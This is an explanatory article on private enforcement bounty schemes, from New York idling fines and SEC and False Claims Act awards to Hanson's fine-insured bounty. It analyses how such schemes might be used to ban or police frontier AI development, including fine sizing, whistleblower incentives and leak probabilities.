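# How bounty schemes for private enforcement could fail when applied to AI development

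## How private enforcement for reward works

Most governments enforce their laws through salaried police officers, inspectors and public prosecutors. Private enforcement for reward is an older practice that still exists alongside this. An enforcer is a private person who reports or sues a person or organisation (the target) for breaking a rule, in order to receive money (the bounty) if the case ends in a penalty. Some enforcers are insiders, who work or used to work for the target, and others hunt for violations professionally. In 695, a king of Kent offered a bounty for catching people who worked on the Sabbath. The United States now pays bounties for exposing securities fraud and fraud against the government, and some writers propose using them to stop or slow dangerous AI development.

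One of the simplest schemes rewards people for reporting idling trucks in New York City. City law forbids idling for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school or park, and a passer-by can film a truck that breaks this rule. According to the city Department of Environmental Protection's *Citizens Air Complaint Program*, the video must run for at least three minutes and four seconds, carry a date and time stamp, and show the licence plate and the company's name. The passer-by has 90 days to upload it. At least two reviewers check the video, and if they accept it, the department issues a summons. The case then goes to a hearing, where the passer-by may have to testify. If the summons is upheld, the company owes a fine. Once the company has paid, the passer-by can get a share by emailing the hearing office to ask for it. In 2020, fines ran from $350 to $2,000 and the share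 was a quarter (Goodman, *Dear Diary How I Caught My First Idler*, 2020).

Every bounty scheme has the same five steps. Someone sets a rule, someone detects a breach, someone proves it to a body with the power to punish, the violator pays a penalty, and the enforcer collects a reward.

Idling is close to the easiest case anyone could design. The rule is a number, the violation happens on a public street, and a phone can record all the proof. The city's hearing office finds accused idlers guilty 90 percent of the time, as Meyer reported in *Watchdog* (2026). The money gets stuck anyway. A complaint typically waits at least 15 months for its hearing, and companies can stretch the wait by rescheduling. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany looked at 13,837 hearings on the calendar for one month of summer 2026 and found that 2,563 of them had moved from an earlier date. One sightseeing bus operator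 had 1,429 violations in this limbo, worth nearly $1 million. A shuttle bus company had paid two of the 84 violations for which the office had found it guilty. (The hearing office answers that its rules are the same for everyone and that it does not allow indefinite delay.)

Amazon had the largest unpaid idling bill in New York City. It paid more than $9 million only after the finance department began a collection drive, according to the City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026). A passer-by can film a truck but cannot collect the fine, so the private scheme still relied on a public agency for its fourth step, collection. People have kept filming anyway. The city had received 62,680 complaints by late May 2026 and expected a record year.

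Normally the city argues the case. Sometimes it declines and lets the passer-by do so, and the passer-by then receives half of the penalty collected, a larger award, under the law as the New York City Council (2018) amended it. Even this small programme therefore has two arrangements, which differ in who controls the case. The main forms of bounty scheme differ in the same way, and also in who pays the enforcer.

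### Tips, suits and fixed awards

In the lightest form of private enforcement, the enforcer supplies information and the government does the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs such a programme under a 2010 law, on terms set out in the U.S. Code. The informant must voluntarily provide original information, which means facts or analysis of their own that the SEC did not already have. If that information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC owes the informant between 10% and 30% of what it collects. Informants can appeal to a federal court if the SEC refuses an award, but they cannot appeal the amount it chooses within that range. Those who use a lawyer can stay anonymous until just before payment. Informants cannot make the SEC act on a tip, and if it doesn't, the programme does not let them take the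 target to court themselves.

The SEC pays the award from a standing fund, which it fills with money from violators, so the informant never has to collect from the violator directly. But the size of the award still depends on how much the SEC has collected. In fiscal year 2025, the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also describes an informant who explained complicated transactions, identified the key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC paid this informant nothing because it had collected nothing at the time of the final order.

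A qui tam suit lets a private enforcer run a legal case. The name shortens a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) traces the idea to a decree of 695, in which King Wihtred of Kent promised anyone who informed on a Sabbath-breaker half the fine and the profits of the offender's labour. The person who brings the suit, called the relator, need not have been harmed by the violation. The best-known modern example is the False Claims Act (FCA), which makes anyone who defrauds the US federal government liable for triple damages.

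A relator starts an FCA suit by filing a complaint in the government's name and giving the government substantially all the evidence. The U.S. Code requires the complaint to stay under seal for at least 60 days, during which the court does not serve it on the target. The government uses that time to decide whether to join, and often needs a judge's permission to take longer. If it joins, its lawyers take over and the relator receives 15% to 25% of what the target pays. If it declines, the relator may continue alone for a share of 25% to 30%.

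Even when a relator carries on alone, the government can dismiss the suit over the relator's objections, as long as the relator has had the chance of a hearing, and it can settle if the court finds the terms fair. Only one relator can sue on a given set of facts, which rewards filing first. A relator who planned the fraud may receive less, and one convicted for a part in it receives nothing. Unlike an SEC informant, a relator can also lose money, because the government does not cover the relator's expenses, and a relator who goes on alone and loses may have to pay the target's legal fees if the claim was clearly frivolous.

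When the government has no role, private enforcement takes the form of a lawsuit with an award that a statute fixes in advance. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described English statutes that gave the whole penalty to any person who would sue for it. Lawyers called this a popular action because the right to sue belonged to the people in general. They reserved the name qui tam for suits in which part of the penalty went to the king, the poor or some public use. In a popular action, the enforcer decides whether to sue without needing an official's approval, and the target pays the enforcer directly.

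Two kinds of American lawsuit resemble bounty schemes but give strangers no financial reason to look for violations. Antitrust and racketeering laws let private people sue for punitive damages, but only if the violation hurt them. The federal water pollution law lets people sue even if the pollution did not hurt them, and it covers their legal fees, but it gives them no share of the penalty.

### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

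The fourth form is by far the most ambitious, and it exists only as a proposal. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described it in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and named it fine-insured bounty (FIB) in a later post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*. Hanson would have private parties detect, prosecute and punish nearly all crime, through three changes that depend on one another.

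Everyone would have to carry liability insurance against their own legal violations, with cover of at least a few million dollars, much as drivers must for accidents. Because insurers could pay large fines on defendants' behalf, courts could punish almost any offence with a fine. The exception is going without insurance, for which a fine would be useless. Anyone could hunt for violations as a business. Hunters would pay for their own investigations, and the first to convince a court would collect a bounty.

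Suppose someone burgles a warehouse. A hunter gathers the evidence at their own expense, sues, and wins. The burglar owes a fine, which their insurer must pay if they do not, and the state pays the hunter a bounty. In Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, the fine F helps fund the bounty B and the victim's compensation C, but the state sets each amount separately, so F need not equal B + C. What happens to the burglar then depends on their contract with the insurer. To get a lower premium, they may have agreed to go to prison if convicted, or to live under a curfew, wear an ankle bracelet, or let the insurer read their email. The state would still decide which acts are crimes, who is guilty, and how large each fine and bounty should be.

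Hanson's main argument for bounties is that public officials protect one another. Police officers can keep quiet about a colleague's crimes, the "blue wall of silence", and prosecutors can decline to pursue the mayor's friends. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, an earlier Overcoming Bias post, Hanson points out that crime labs and corruption investigators often report to the police chief whom a scandal would embarrass. Such people lose little by staying silent, whereas a hunter who stays silent gives up a bounty that any rival can take. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says hunters would "happily turn on each other", just as one can hire a lawyer today to sue another lawyer.

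This seems right as long as there is competition. A few large firms that met in the same courtrooms every week would have much the same reasons to protect each other as police officers do, and Hanson accepts that the scheme might need especially strong antitrust rules. Whether hunters would behave better than police in other respects is an empirical question. Hanson lists the historical complaints against hunters, including faked evidence and threats against jurors, and replies that police have done all of these things too and that he knows of no evidence that police do them less. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that police behave well, but it doesn't show that hunters would behave better.

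Competition between hunters might also fail to stop insurers from avoiding keeping records of what their clients do. A commenter on *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson's short summary of the scheme on Overcoming Bias, noticed that an insurer loses money when a court convicts its client. If hunters can demand the insurer's monitoring records, the insurer does best to keep none. As a partial answer, Hanson's summary proposes larger fines for clients who choose more privacy, scaled up by a factor that betting markets would estimate. Nobody has tried this. In the original Overcoming Bias proposal, Hanson also admits to being unsure what rights hunters should have to search for evidence or to own what they find. This uncertainty matters little for a truck on a public street, but a great deal for anything that happens inside a company. The essay *Fine Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, which applies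 the scheme to AI developers, relies on co-workers to report each other.

### Rewards for flaws and protection from retaliation

Technology companies also offer "bug bounties", which work differently from enforcement bounties. A company invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its software and pays those who find them. AI developers have adopted the practice. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) describes a 2022 contest in which OpenAI received 1,500 entries about problematic outputs from ChatGPT and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. The company chooses the prize criteria, pays the finder itself and usually wants to hear about the flaw. The flaw need not violate any rule, and no one has to prove anything to a court. Most of the difficulties with enforcement bounties arise because the target would much rather the enforcer had found nothing.

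Laws against retaliation are separate from bounties, although the same statutes often contain both. Under the FCA, an employee fired for helping to expose fraud can win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses, and securities law has a similar rule. These remedies try to put people back where they would have been. They reduce what an employee loses by speaking up but offer no reward for doing so, and they do nothing for the stranger with a camera, who had no job to lose. An insider may well want both kinds of law, since a bounty that arrives years later doesn't cover living expenses in the meantime.

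A bounty scheme can fail at any of its five steps. The fine or the bounty may be the wrong size. The target may be too poor to pay, or may pay the enforcer to keep quiet. Enforcers may accuse the innocent, provoke a violation, or let a violation grow to collect a larger bounty. The rule may be too vague to apply, enforcers may be unable to get the evidence, and the target may move to another country. A government may also shut down a case it dislikes, or the whole scheme.

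## Proposals to use bounties against dangerous AI development

Some advocates of bounties want governments to ban the development of more powerful AI, with fines high enough to deter everyone from breaking the ban. Others would leave development legal and pay informants who report companies for breaking safety rules. The writing about bans is informal and builds on Hanson's fine-insured bounty.

A 2022 essay on using bounties to deter AI development imagines an Arkansas law that fines people $1,000 for trying to advance AI and gives the money to whoever reported them. In this scenario, most people can't spare $1,000, so they avoid AI work. They also avoid joining any organisation that does it, because one colleague could report the whole staff at once and collect $1,000 for each person. The author, who calls the scheme "hare-brained", chose the figure for illustration and thinks that anyone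 who expects AI to end the world should want a much higher one.

Extinction Bounties, an online policy project, proposes that governments set enormous fines for a few activities that could end civilisation, such as training a new frontier AI model (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) or trying to create a superbug in a laboratory. The exact boundary of what is punishable would stay a little vague. Anyone in the world who supplied evidence that led to a conviction would earn a bounty, which the convicted person would pay them directly. The project mistakenly likens this direct payment to the SEC programme, but the SEC pays informants from its own fund. Insurers would sell cover against the fines, partly to protect ordinary software engineers from false accusations.

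Hanson would use fine-insured bounties against nearly all crime. Extinction Bounties considers them too harsh for everyday life, where occasionally giving a warning or ignoring an offence helps preserve privacy and proportion. It also expects a narrow scheme to appeal to more governments, because each could keep its own criminal code and nobody lobbies for the collapse of civilisation. That last point is true but doesn't help much, because leading AI companies do lobby, and the scheme would fine people for training new frontier models, which is the ordinary business of all those companies.

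### Why private enforcers might make a ban work

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* describes a hypothetical law that fines people $1,000 for dropping a sweet wrapper and gives the money to whoever reports them first. A $50 camera then earns back twenty times its price by catching one offender, so people put up cameras, some do it for a living, and insurers start selling policies. Extinction Bounties predicts that enforcers would soon catch close to 100% of offenders. This is a guess, and New York's trouble with idling trucks suggests that collecting a fine can be hard even when filming the offence is easy. For the argument to apply to AI, it must also be true that large AI projects can't stay secret, insiders will report them for money, insurers will watch their clients, and researchers will choose other work.

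The claim about secrecy is the most convincing. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, the money to buy them, and staff with many different skills, all of which leave traces, according to Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*. But people can know about a project without knowing that it breaks a rule. Everyone who works on the project has seen the violation if training a frontier model is itself the offence, but perhaps only a few people have if the offence is skipping a safety test. Fewer people could also know anything as AI takes over more of the research. Congress is already considering that possibility, and one bill would in effect let a federal body ban fully automated AI research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

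Whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud in other industries to light, and internal audits only 16.5%, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, expects AI insiders to remain a key source of information however good the government's other sources become. Neither point shows that money would make more insiders talk. According to Extinction Bounties, a life-changing bounty would leave people at an AI company unable to trust a colleague, an intern or a boss. But such a bounty would have to compete with very high pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, as Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*.

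Insurers would lose money whenever a client broke the ban, so they would have a reason to watch their clients. In the 2022 essay's version, someone with a history of buying GPUs, the chips that train AI models, pays a higher premium, much as a driver with a history of running red lights does. The insurer can raise the premium on suspicion, without proof. The author also counts it as an advantage that someone whose computer virus recorded GPU activity on a large scale could sell the data to insurers and enforcers.

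Insurers have pushed customers in other industries to be safer. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* credits aviation insurers with pushing airlines to adopt black boxes, weather radar and better engines. LawAI describes car insurers who offer safety training and track how their customers drive, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims. But many American insurers have become unwilling to cover AI. By April 2026, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An advocate of a ban might welcome this, since many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. But an AI company rich enough to operate without insurance would have no insurer monitoring it.

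*The Forward* includes a short story about how researchers might choose other work. Dr Lee, a scientist with a job offer from a farming start-up, needs personal liability insurance before she can begin. Her insurer has bought evidence that the company is cutting corners, and wants a quarter of her pay. Other recruits face similar terms and stay away, and the company goes bankrupt within months. The insurer is then rumoured to have sold the evidence to the company's founder for far more than it had paid. Extinction Bounties tells this story to recommend the scheme, but the insurer never reports anyone and profits by keeping the evidence quiet.

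Real researchers might well behave like the recruits in the story. The 2022 essay argues that the few people able to advance AI have many other options, and that almost none of them would choose to do it alone and in hiding. This is plausible for someone relying on their own savings. But a company that can offer a recruit $100 million can also pay the recruit's premiums, so the fine has to be large enough to deter the company.

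Proposals differ widely on how large the penalties should be. *Extinction Bounties* suggests that a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient. *Foom Liability*, a related proposal for penalties and compulsory insurance, suggests about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, arguing that much larger penalties would leave the field to the very richest organisations. It also leaves open who would have to be insured. One hard case is a free copy of a leading model, which is unlikely to be smarter than the original but might attract more reckless users.

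Extinction Bounties lists objections to its own scheme in *The Catches*. Enforcers might take a bribe from an AI company instead of reporting it, or harass innocent organisations with weak accusations. Researchers might also abandon useful work, including work on AI safety, for fear of breaking a rule by accident. Extinction Bounties replies that enforcers earn nothing without a conviction, which discourages baseless claims, and it expects careful drafting to deal with the other problems. In *Next Steps*, it asks for trials in other fields before anyone applies the scheme to AI.

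Such trials could show whether private enforcers catch more offenders than the police do, but not how to get governments to agree on a ban. Extinction Bounties acknowledges that risky AI projects would move elsewhere if only one or two countries adopted the scheme, and it favors a global treaty. A bounty might help enforce that treaty, but advocates would first have to persuade governments to sign it.

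### Paying informants under ordinary safety rules

Beri and Baker's proposal is much closer to existing practice. They want a government office to take tips about AI companies, investigate them, and pay informants a share of any penalty. They would start from the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays and probably go higher, because an insider may be giving up a lucrative career and the goodwill of colleagues in a close-knit industry.

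Beri and Baker studied why people speak up by choosing 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recording dozens of details about each from interviews and news reports. At least 26 of the 30 people had a moral motive, and only eight had a financial one. These figures are weak evidence against bounties, because only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them, and the lists leave out everyone who kept quiet. Experiments provide better evidence, and Beri and Baker cite a review of them which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

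The cases are more useful for understanding what deters people from reporting. Employers retaliated against at least 17 of the 30. At least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. A bounty can make up for a lost job, but an understaffed agency may still leave tips unread. Beri and Baker therefore also want a well-funded office, legal protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, and advice for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

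Beri and Baker are less worried about false tips, which they argue do little harm to compliance as long as the office rarely punishes anyone because of one. Companies that expected a fine whether or not they obeyed the rules would have no reason to obey. This seems right about deterrence, but it leaves out the work of checking tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Another common worry is that people who would have spoken up on principle will stop doing so once money is involved. Beri and Baker say the experiments on this conflict, and they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

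Beri and Baker also suggest that it may be better to expand a programme gradually. A government that began with very high penalties and rewards might turn AI companies against later rules, and the companies could cite the generous bounties as a reason to refuse audits. Fines on the scale proposed in Extinction Bounties would provoke this resistance.

These proposals rest on little research. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for qui tam suits against AI developers.

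### What the law offers AI informants now

General bounty laws already cover some misconduct by AI companies. Someone who knows that a company deceived investors about its models can send a tip to the SEC, or bring an FCA suit if the company lied to win a federal contract. Neither law makes it an offence to build dangerous AI. The main AI-specific laws address dangerous development more directly, but they do not pay informants.

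California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some insiders but does not pay them. It applies only to the biggest AI companies and stops them from using confidentiality agreements to silence their staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. To be protected, an insider must report a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

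New York (in its RAISE Act) and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties for companies rather than rewards for informants. According to EA Crux Project's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, a 2019 EU directive requires member states to set up reporting channels and protect the people who use them from retaliation. The directive does not require anyone to pay those people. The EU's AI Act extends the same protection to people who report violations of the Act.

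Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI insiders the first US federal protection designed for them. The bill covers employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* treats this as the bill's most important feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are still legal. A bounty could not address those risks, because an enforcer's reward depends on a penalty and companies are not penalized for dangers that are legal.

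The bill's supporters want to strengthen it, but not by adding a reward. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) worry that the bill could leave out contractors who test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. They suggest changes to whom and which disclosures the bill covers, and to its penalties, remedies and reporting channels. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would protect insiders who go public after other channels have failed or when the danger is serious and imminent.

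Three broader bills would regulate the most advanced models directly. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have required independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills and mention no payments to informants.

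The SAFE AI Act would create penalties from which a later law could pay bounties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention rewards. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November 2026. For now, the closest proposal in Congress to an AI bounty is a bill on chip smuggling, which, according to Lawfare, would pay informants 10% to 30% of any penalty.

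Safety groups have not made bounties a priority either. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They named whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserve attention, but did not mention bounties or other payments. Putting binding standards first makes some sense, because an enforcer can't earn a bounty until there is a binding rule to enforce.

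## Setting the fine and the bounty

A government running a bounty scheme must set a fine that deters people from breaking the rule and a bounty that makes it worthwhile to catch those who break it anyway. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how large each should be and whether they should be equal, mostly with ordinary crime in mind.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose a factory can save $600 by tipping a load of waste into a river, where it does $1,000 of damage. The authorities catch and punish one dumper in ten. A fine of $1,000 then costs the factory an average of only $100 a load, so dumping pays. For anyone who goes by average gains and losses, a fine deters if

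p × F > g

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and g is the offender's gain. This factory will stop once the fine exceeds $6,000.

The government could start from the damage instead. If h is the harm, then setting

F = h / p

makes the average penalty equal to the harm, which here means a fine of $10,000. A second factory that saves $3,000 by dumping would carry on, because it expects to lose only $1,000 a load. Stopping it would take a fine of more than $30,000.

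Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, traces the first rule to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, eighteenth-century reformers who wanted to make crime unprofitable. The second comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker's rule suits activities that are useful but have harmful side effects. For example, a railway that has to pay for the harm its accidents cause will cancel only the services that are worth less than that harm.

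Advocates of a ban want nobody to train a new frontier model, however profitable it would be, so they need a fine that exceeds the company's gain from training it. A government that only wants companies to take account of the risks they impose on others can base the fine on the harm.

If an AI project has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught, dividing by 0.5 gives a fine of $20 billion. A developer who was caught would owe this for taking the risk, whether or not anything went wrong. If the government instead fined developers only after a disaster, the fine under the same rule would be $20 trillion, which no company could pay.

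Nobody can measure the 0.1% risk. Scientists can test a river, but estimates of the danger from an AI project differ enormously, and the fine is proportional to the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would set the fine at $2 billion, and someone who puts it at 10% would set it at $2 trillion. Even the $20 billion fine would not enforce a ban on a company that expected to make $30 billion from its model. The fine would have to exceed $60 billion, and raising it beyond the company's total wealth would not add any deterrence.

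Very large fines for lesser violations can also remove the deterrent against worse ones, a problem that Bentham noticed. Hylton explains that if the law executes both purse snatchers and murderers, a purse snatcher may as well kill the victim to make the theft easier. Similarly, an AI company that would lose everything for training a slightly oversized model has no further reason to avoid releasing a dangerous one. Extinction Bounties suggests a fine equal to all the money in the world, which would have this effect unless lesser violations carried much smaller fines.

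### Paying enforcers the whole fine

A $10,000 fine that falls on one dumper in ten costs dumpers the same on average as a $100,000 fine that falls on one in a hundred, but the second needs much less detective work. In Becker's model, high fines with little enforcement are therefore better, since a fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas investigators and courts use up resources. The government has to keep enforcement low on purpose, which it can do by limiting the police budget, but private enforcers would decide for themselves how much to enforce.

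Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting enforcers keep the whole fine, mainly to prevent bribery. An inspector on a salary gains little by reporting a violation that carries a $10,000 fine, while the violator would pay almost $10,000 to stop the report. An inspector who kept the whole fine would lose money by taking any bribe the violator was willing to offer. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the proposal as one in which private firms would investigate, catch and prosecute offenders, keep everything the offenders paid, and cover the defendant's legal costs if the firm lost the case. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* counts this as a forerunner of Hanson's scheme, though Hanson would pay enforcers less than the fine.

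Landes and Posner modeled such a system and found that it would spend too much on catching offenders. They assumed that many equally efficient firms compete, that the first to convict an offender gets the fine, and that courts never convict the innocent. They also assumed that private firms and the government face the same costs, and that offenders cannot turn themselves in and keep the money.

Under these assumptions, new firms enter until nobody makes a profit, so the industry's total spending equals the fines it collects. For each offence, solved or not, enforcers spend an average of p × F. In the river example, that is $1,000 a load, as much as the dumping costs. If the legislature raises the fine to $100,000, hoping to need less enforcement, each conviction becomes ten times as valuable and firms work harder for it. The number of convictions may rise or fall, because the higher fine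 also deters some offenders, but the chance of punishment always rises. The legislature's best option is a lower fine than it would set under public enforcement, but even that produces more enforcement than it wants.

Landes and Posner reached this result by comparing private enforcement with a perfectly run public agency, and they say that a comparison with real agencies might come out differently. The problem they describe also disappears when offenders are nearly certain to be caught, because more effort can't raise the chance of punishment. But enforcers may then create a different kind of waste by racing to file first and duplicating one another's costs. If a violation does $9 of harm and costs $1 to prove, the fine should be $10, and whoever files first makes $9 for almost no work. An openly advertised training run that broke a ban would probably set off such a race.

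Private enforcers can also enforce too little, as the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980. He assumed that offenders can't pay more than they own and that private enforcers have to cover their costs out of fines. Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm, the offender has $50,000, and catching the offender costs $80,000. No private firm would take the case. A government would, if catching such offenders prevented enough harm, because it can cover the $30,000 loss from taxes.

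Polinsky also pointed out that successful deterrence reduces an enforcer's income. Garoupa and Klerman explain in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* why this matters most when a single firm does all the enforcing. That firm knows that fewer people will offend if it catches more offenders, so it limits its enforcement. A small firm among many ignores this effect because its rivals bear most of the lost income. A later model, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, strengthens Polinsky's argument that a government may be unable to get intensive monitoring from enforcers it pays per detection.

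For AI, bounties are likely to attract too many investigators to some targets and too few to others. A company that could pay a $20 billion fine would attract too many if they could keep the whole fine. A small group secretly modifying a copied model might be just as dangerous, but private enforcers would not pursue it because it would be harder to find and have little money to pay a fine.

Professional enforcers would also be hard to retain under a successful ban. Landes and Posner compare enforcers to fishing boats on a lake, whose catch depends on how many fish there are. Only a few organisations can train frontier models, and if the ban deterred most of them, professional enforcers would earn almost nothing from bounties. The scheme would then rely on insiders, who have another job and may come across evidence without looking for it.

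### Why Hanson would pay less than the fine

In the Overcoming Bias post on blackmail, Hanson argues that the fine should usually be much larger than the bounty.

The argument starts from the same free entry that Landes and Posner assumed. If a bounty exceeds the average cost of earning it, more enforcers join in until the profit is gone. Their costs per conviction therefore end up close to the bounty, which we can call B. These costs are part of the harm that a violation does to society, so Hanson adds them to the fine:

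F = h / p + B

With a bounty of $2,000, the fine for dumping waste becomes $12,000. Enforcers spend about $200 for every load dumped, on top of the $1,000 of damage, so enforcement is a sixth of the total cost. This share always equals the bounty divided by the fine (B/F). If the bounty were nearly as large as the fine, most of the cost of the violation would come from people trying to catch violators. Hanson thinks it would then be tempting to make the activity legal, unless it would become much more common without a fine. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) supports the general idea of adding enforcement costs to the fine, but only the costs that grow with the number of offenders.

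For the AI project, a $100 million bounty would raise the fine from $20 billion to $20.1 billion. The bounty would match the largest signing bonuses that Altman described and could be life-changing for an engineer, even though it would be only 0.5% of the fine. But the $20 billion gap between the fine and the bounty would give the target a strong reason to pay the enforcer for silence.

Hanson's argument is weaker for insiders than for professionals. An engineer who already knows about a violation doesn't need to spend $100 million to discover it, so most of a large bounty would be a windfall rather than spending on enforcement. Hanson accepts that amateurs who stumble on evidence work more cheaply than professionals. There would still be some waste if people took jobs at AI companies hoping to find something to report, or broke into the companies' computers. Even so, enforcement costs are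 a weaker reason for governments to keep bounties small in AI than in ordinary crime.

Governments may not know in advance how hard a violation will be to prove. In his original Overcoming Bias proposal, Hanson suggests a bounty that starts low and rises with the time since the crime, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones eventually become worth pursuing. An enforcer who already had the evidence might then wait for a larger bounty, though a rival could file first.

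A government that keeps the difference between the fine and the bounty has a reason to set fines too high. Hylton mentions Ferguson, Missouri, where the US Justice Department found that the local police had used fines excessively to raise revenue. Hanson recognises the danger and would separate the people who set the fines from those who spend the money. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests letting potential victims choose the fine for harming them if they pay a fee that rises with the fine. That might work for insults, Hanson's example, but a disaster that could kill anyone has no particular victim to choose the fine. For such harms, Hanson proposes only that groups find some way to pay together.

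### Whether a large project must leak

All these calculations depend on p, the chance of punishment. Advocates of bounties expect it to be high for AI because a frontier project involves so many people, any of whom could report it. If n people know about a violation, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, then the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q) is the chance that one person stays silent, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n people do.

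| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 3% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

The bottom row shows the advocates' case. Even if 97 out of 100 people would never talk, the project would probably leak. A bounty that raised each person's chance of talking from 1% to 3% would make a leak almost certain. Nobody has measured these chances for AI staff, so the 1% and 3% are only illustrations.

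The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, and people at the same company often don't. They may have signed the same confidentiality agreement and hold shares that would lose value together. Many joined because they believed in the project. Suppose there is a 90% chance that morale is good, in which case nobody reports, and a 10% chance that it has collapsed, in which case each person has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 reports is now only about 10%, because nobody reports unless morale has collapsed.

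A larger bounty may not help much here. If it tripled the chance that each unhappy employee reports, from 10% to 30%, the overall chance of a leak would stay at about 10%. But if it gave each employee even a 1% chance of reporting while morale was good, the chance of a leak would rise to about 67%. The leak argument therefore depends on whether a bounty can persuade people to report when they like their employer and think the work is safe. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowers feared retaliation and being ignored, and these fears could also keep a whole staff quiet at once.

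Shared expectations can also encourage reporting. Only the first to report gets the bounty, so an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report has a reason to hurry. A rumour of an investigation might lead employees who had stayed silent to rush to report first. This is the strongest reason to think that bounties could have a larger effect than the simple formula suggests, but it applies only if employees already have some doubt that their colleagues will stay silent.

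Companies can also make a report less likely by limiting how many people know about an offence. If only five of the 100 know about a skipped safety test, the chance of a report falls from 63% to 5%, or from 95% to 14% using the higher chance that each person reports. Garoupa and Klerman's work suggests that limiting who knows also makes bribery more effective. A single bribe can end the matter if only one enforcer has the information, but if many could learn of the offence, bribing one is futile because another will prosecute.

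Finally, a report doesn't always lead to a conviction. Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone reports the project, a 50% chance that the agency follows up, and a 70% chance that it then wins the case. The chance of punishment is about 33%, and the fine for the AI project rises from $20 billion to $30 billion. A government could bring the fine back down to $20 billion by hiring more investigators, even if no more insiders came forward.

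### Lower fines for those who confess

A target that expects its staff to report it might prefer to report itself first. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the fine should be for people who confess. In its basic model, an authority investigates people at random and charges anyone it finds guilty the full fine. People who confess beforehand pay the full fine multiplied by the chance that the authority would have caught them, or slightly less.

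The factory with a one in ten chance of paying $10,000 would pay $1,000 if it confessed. Dumping is no more attractive than before, because the factory expects to lose $1,000 either way. But the authority no longer has to investigate the factories that confess, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

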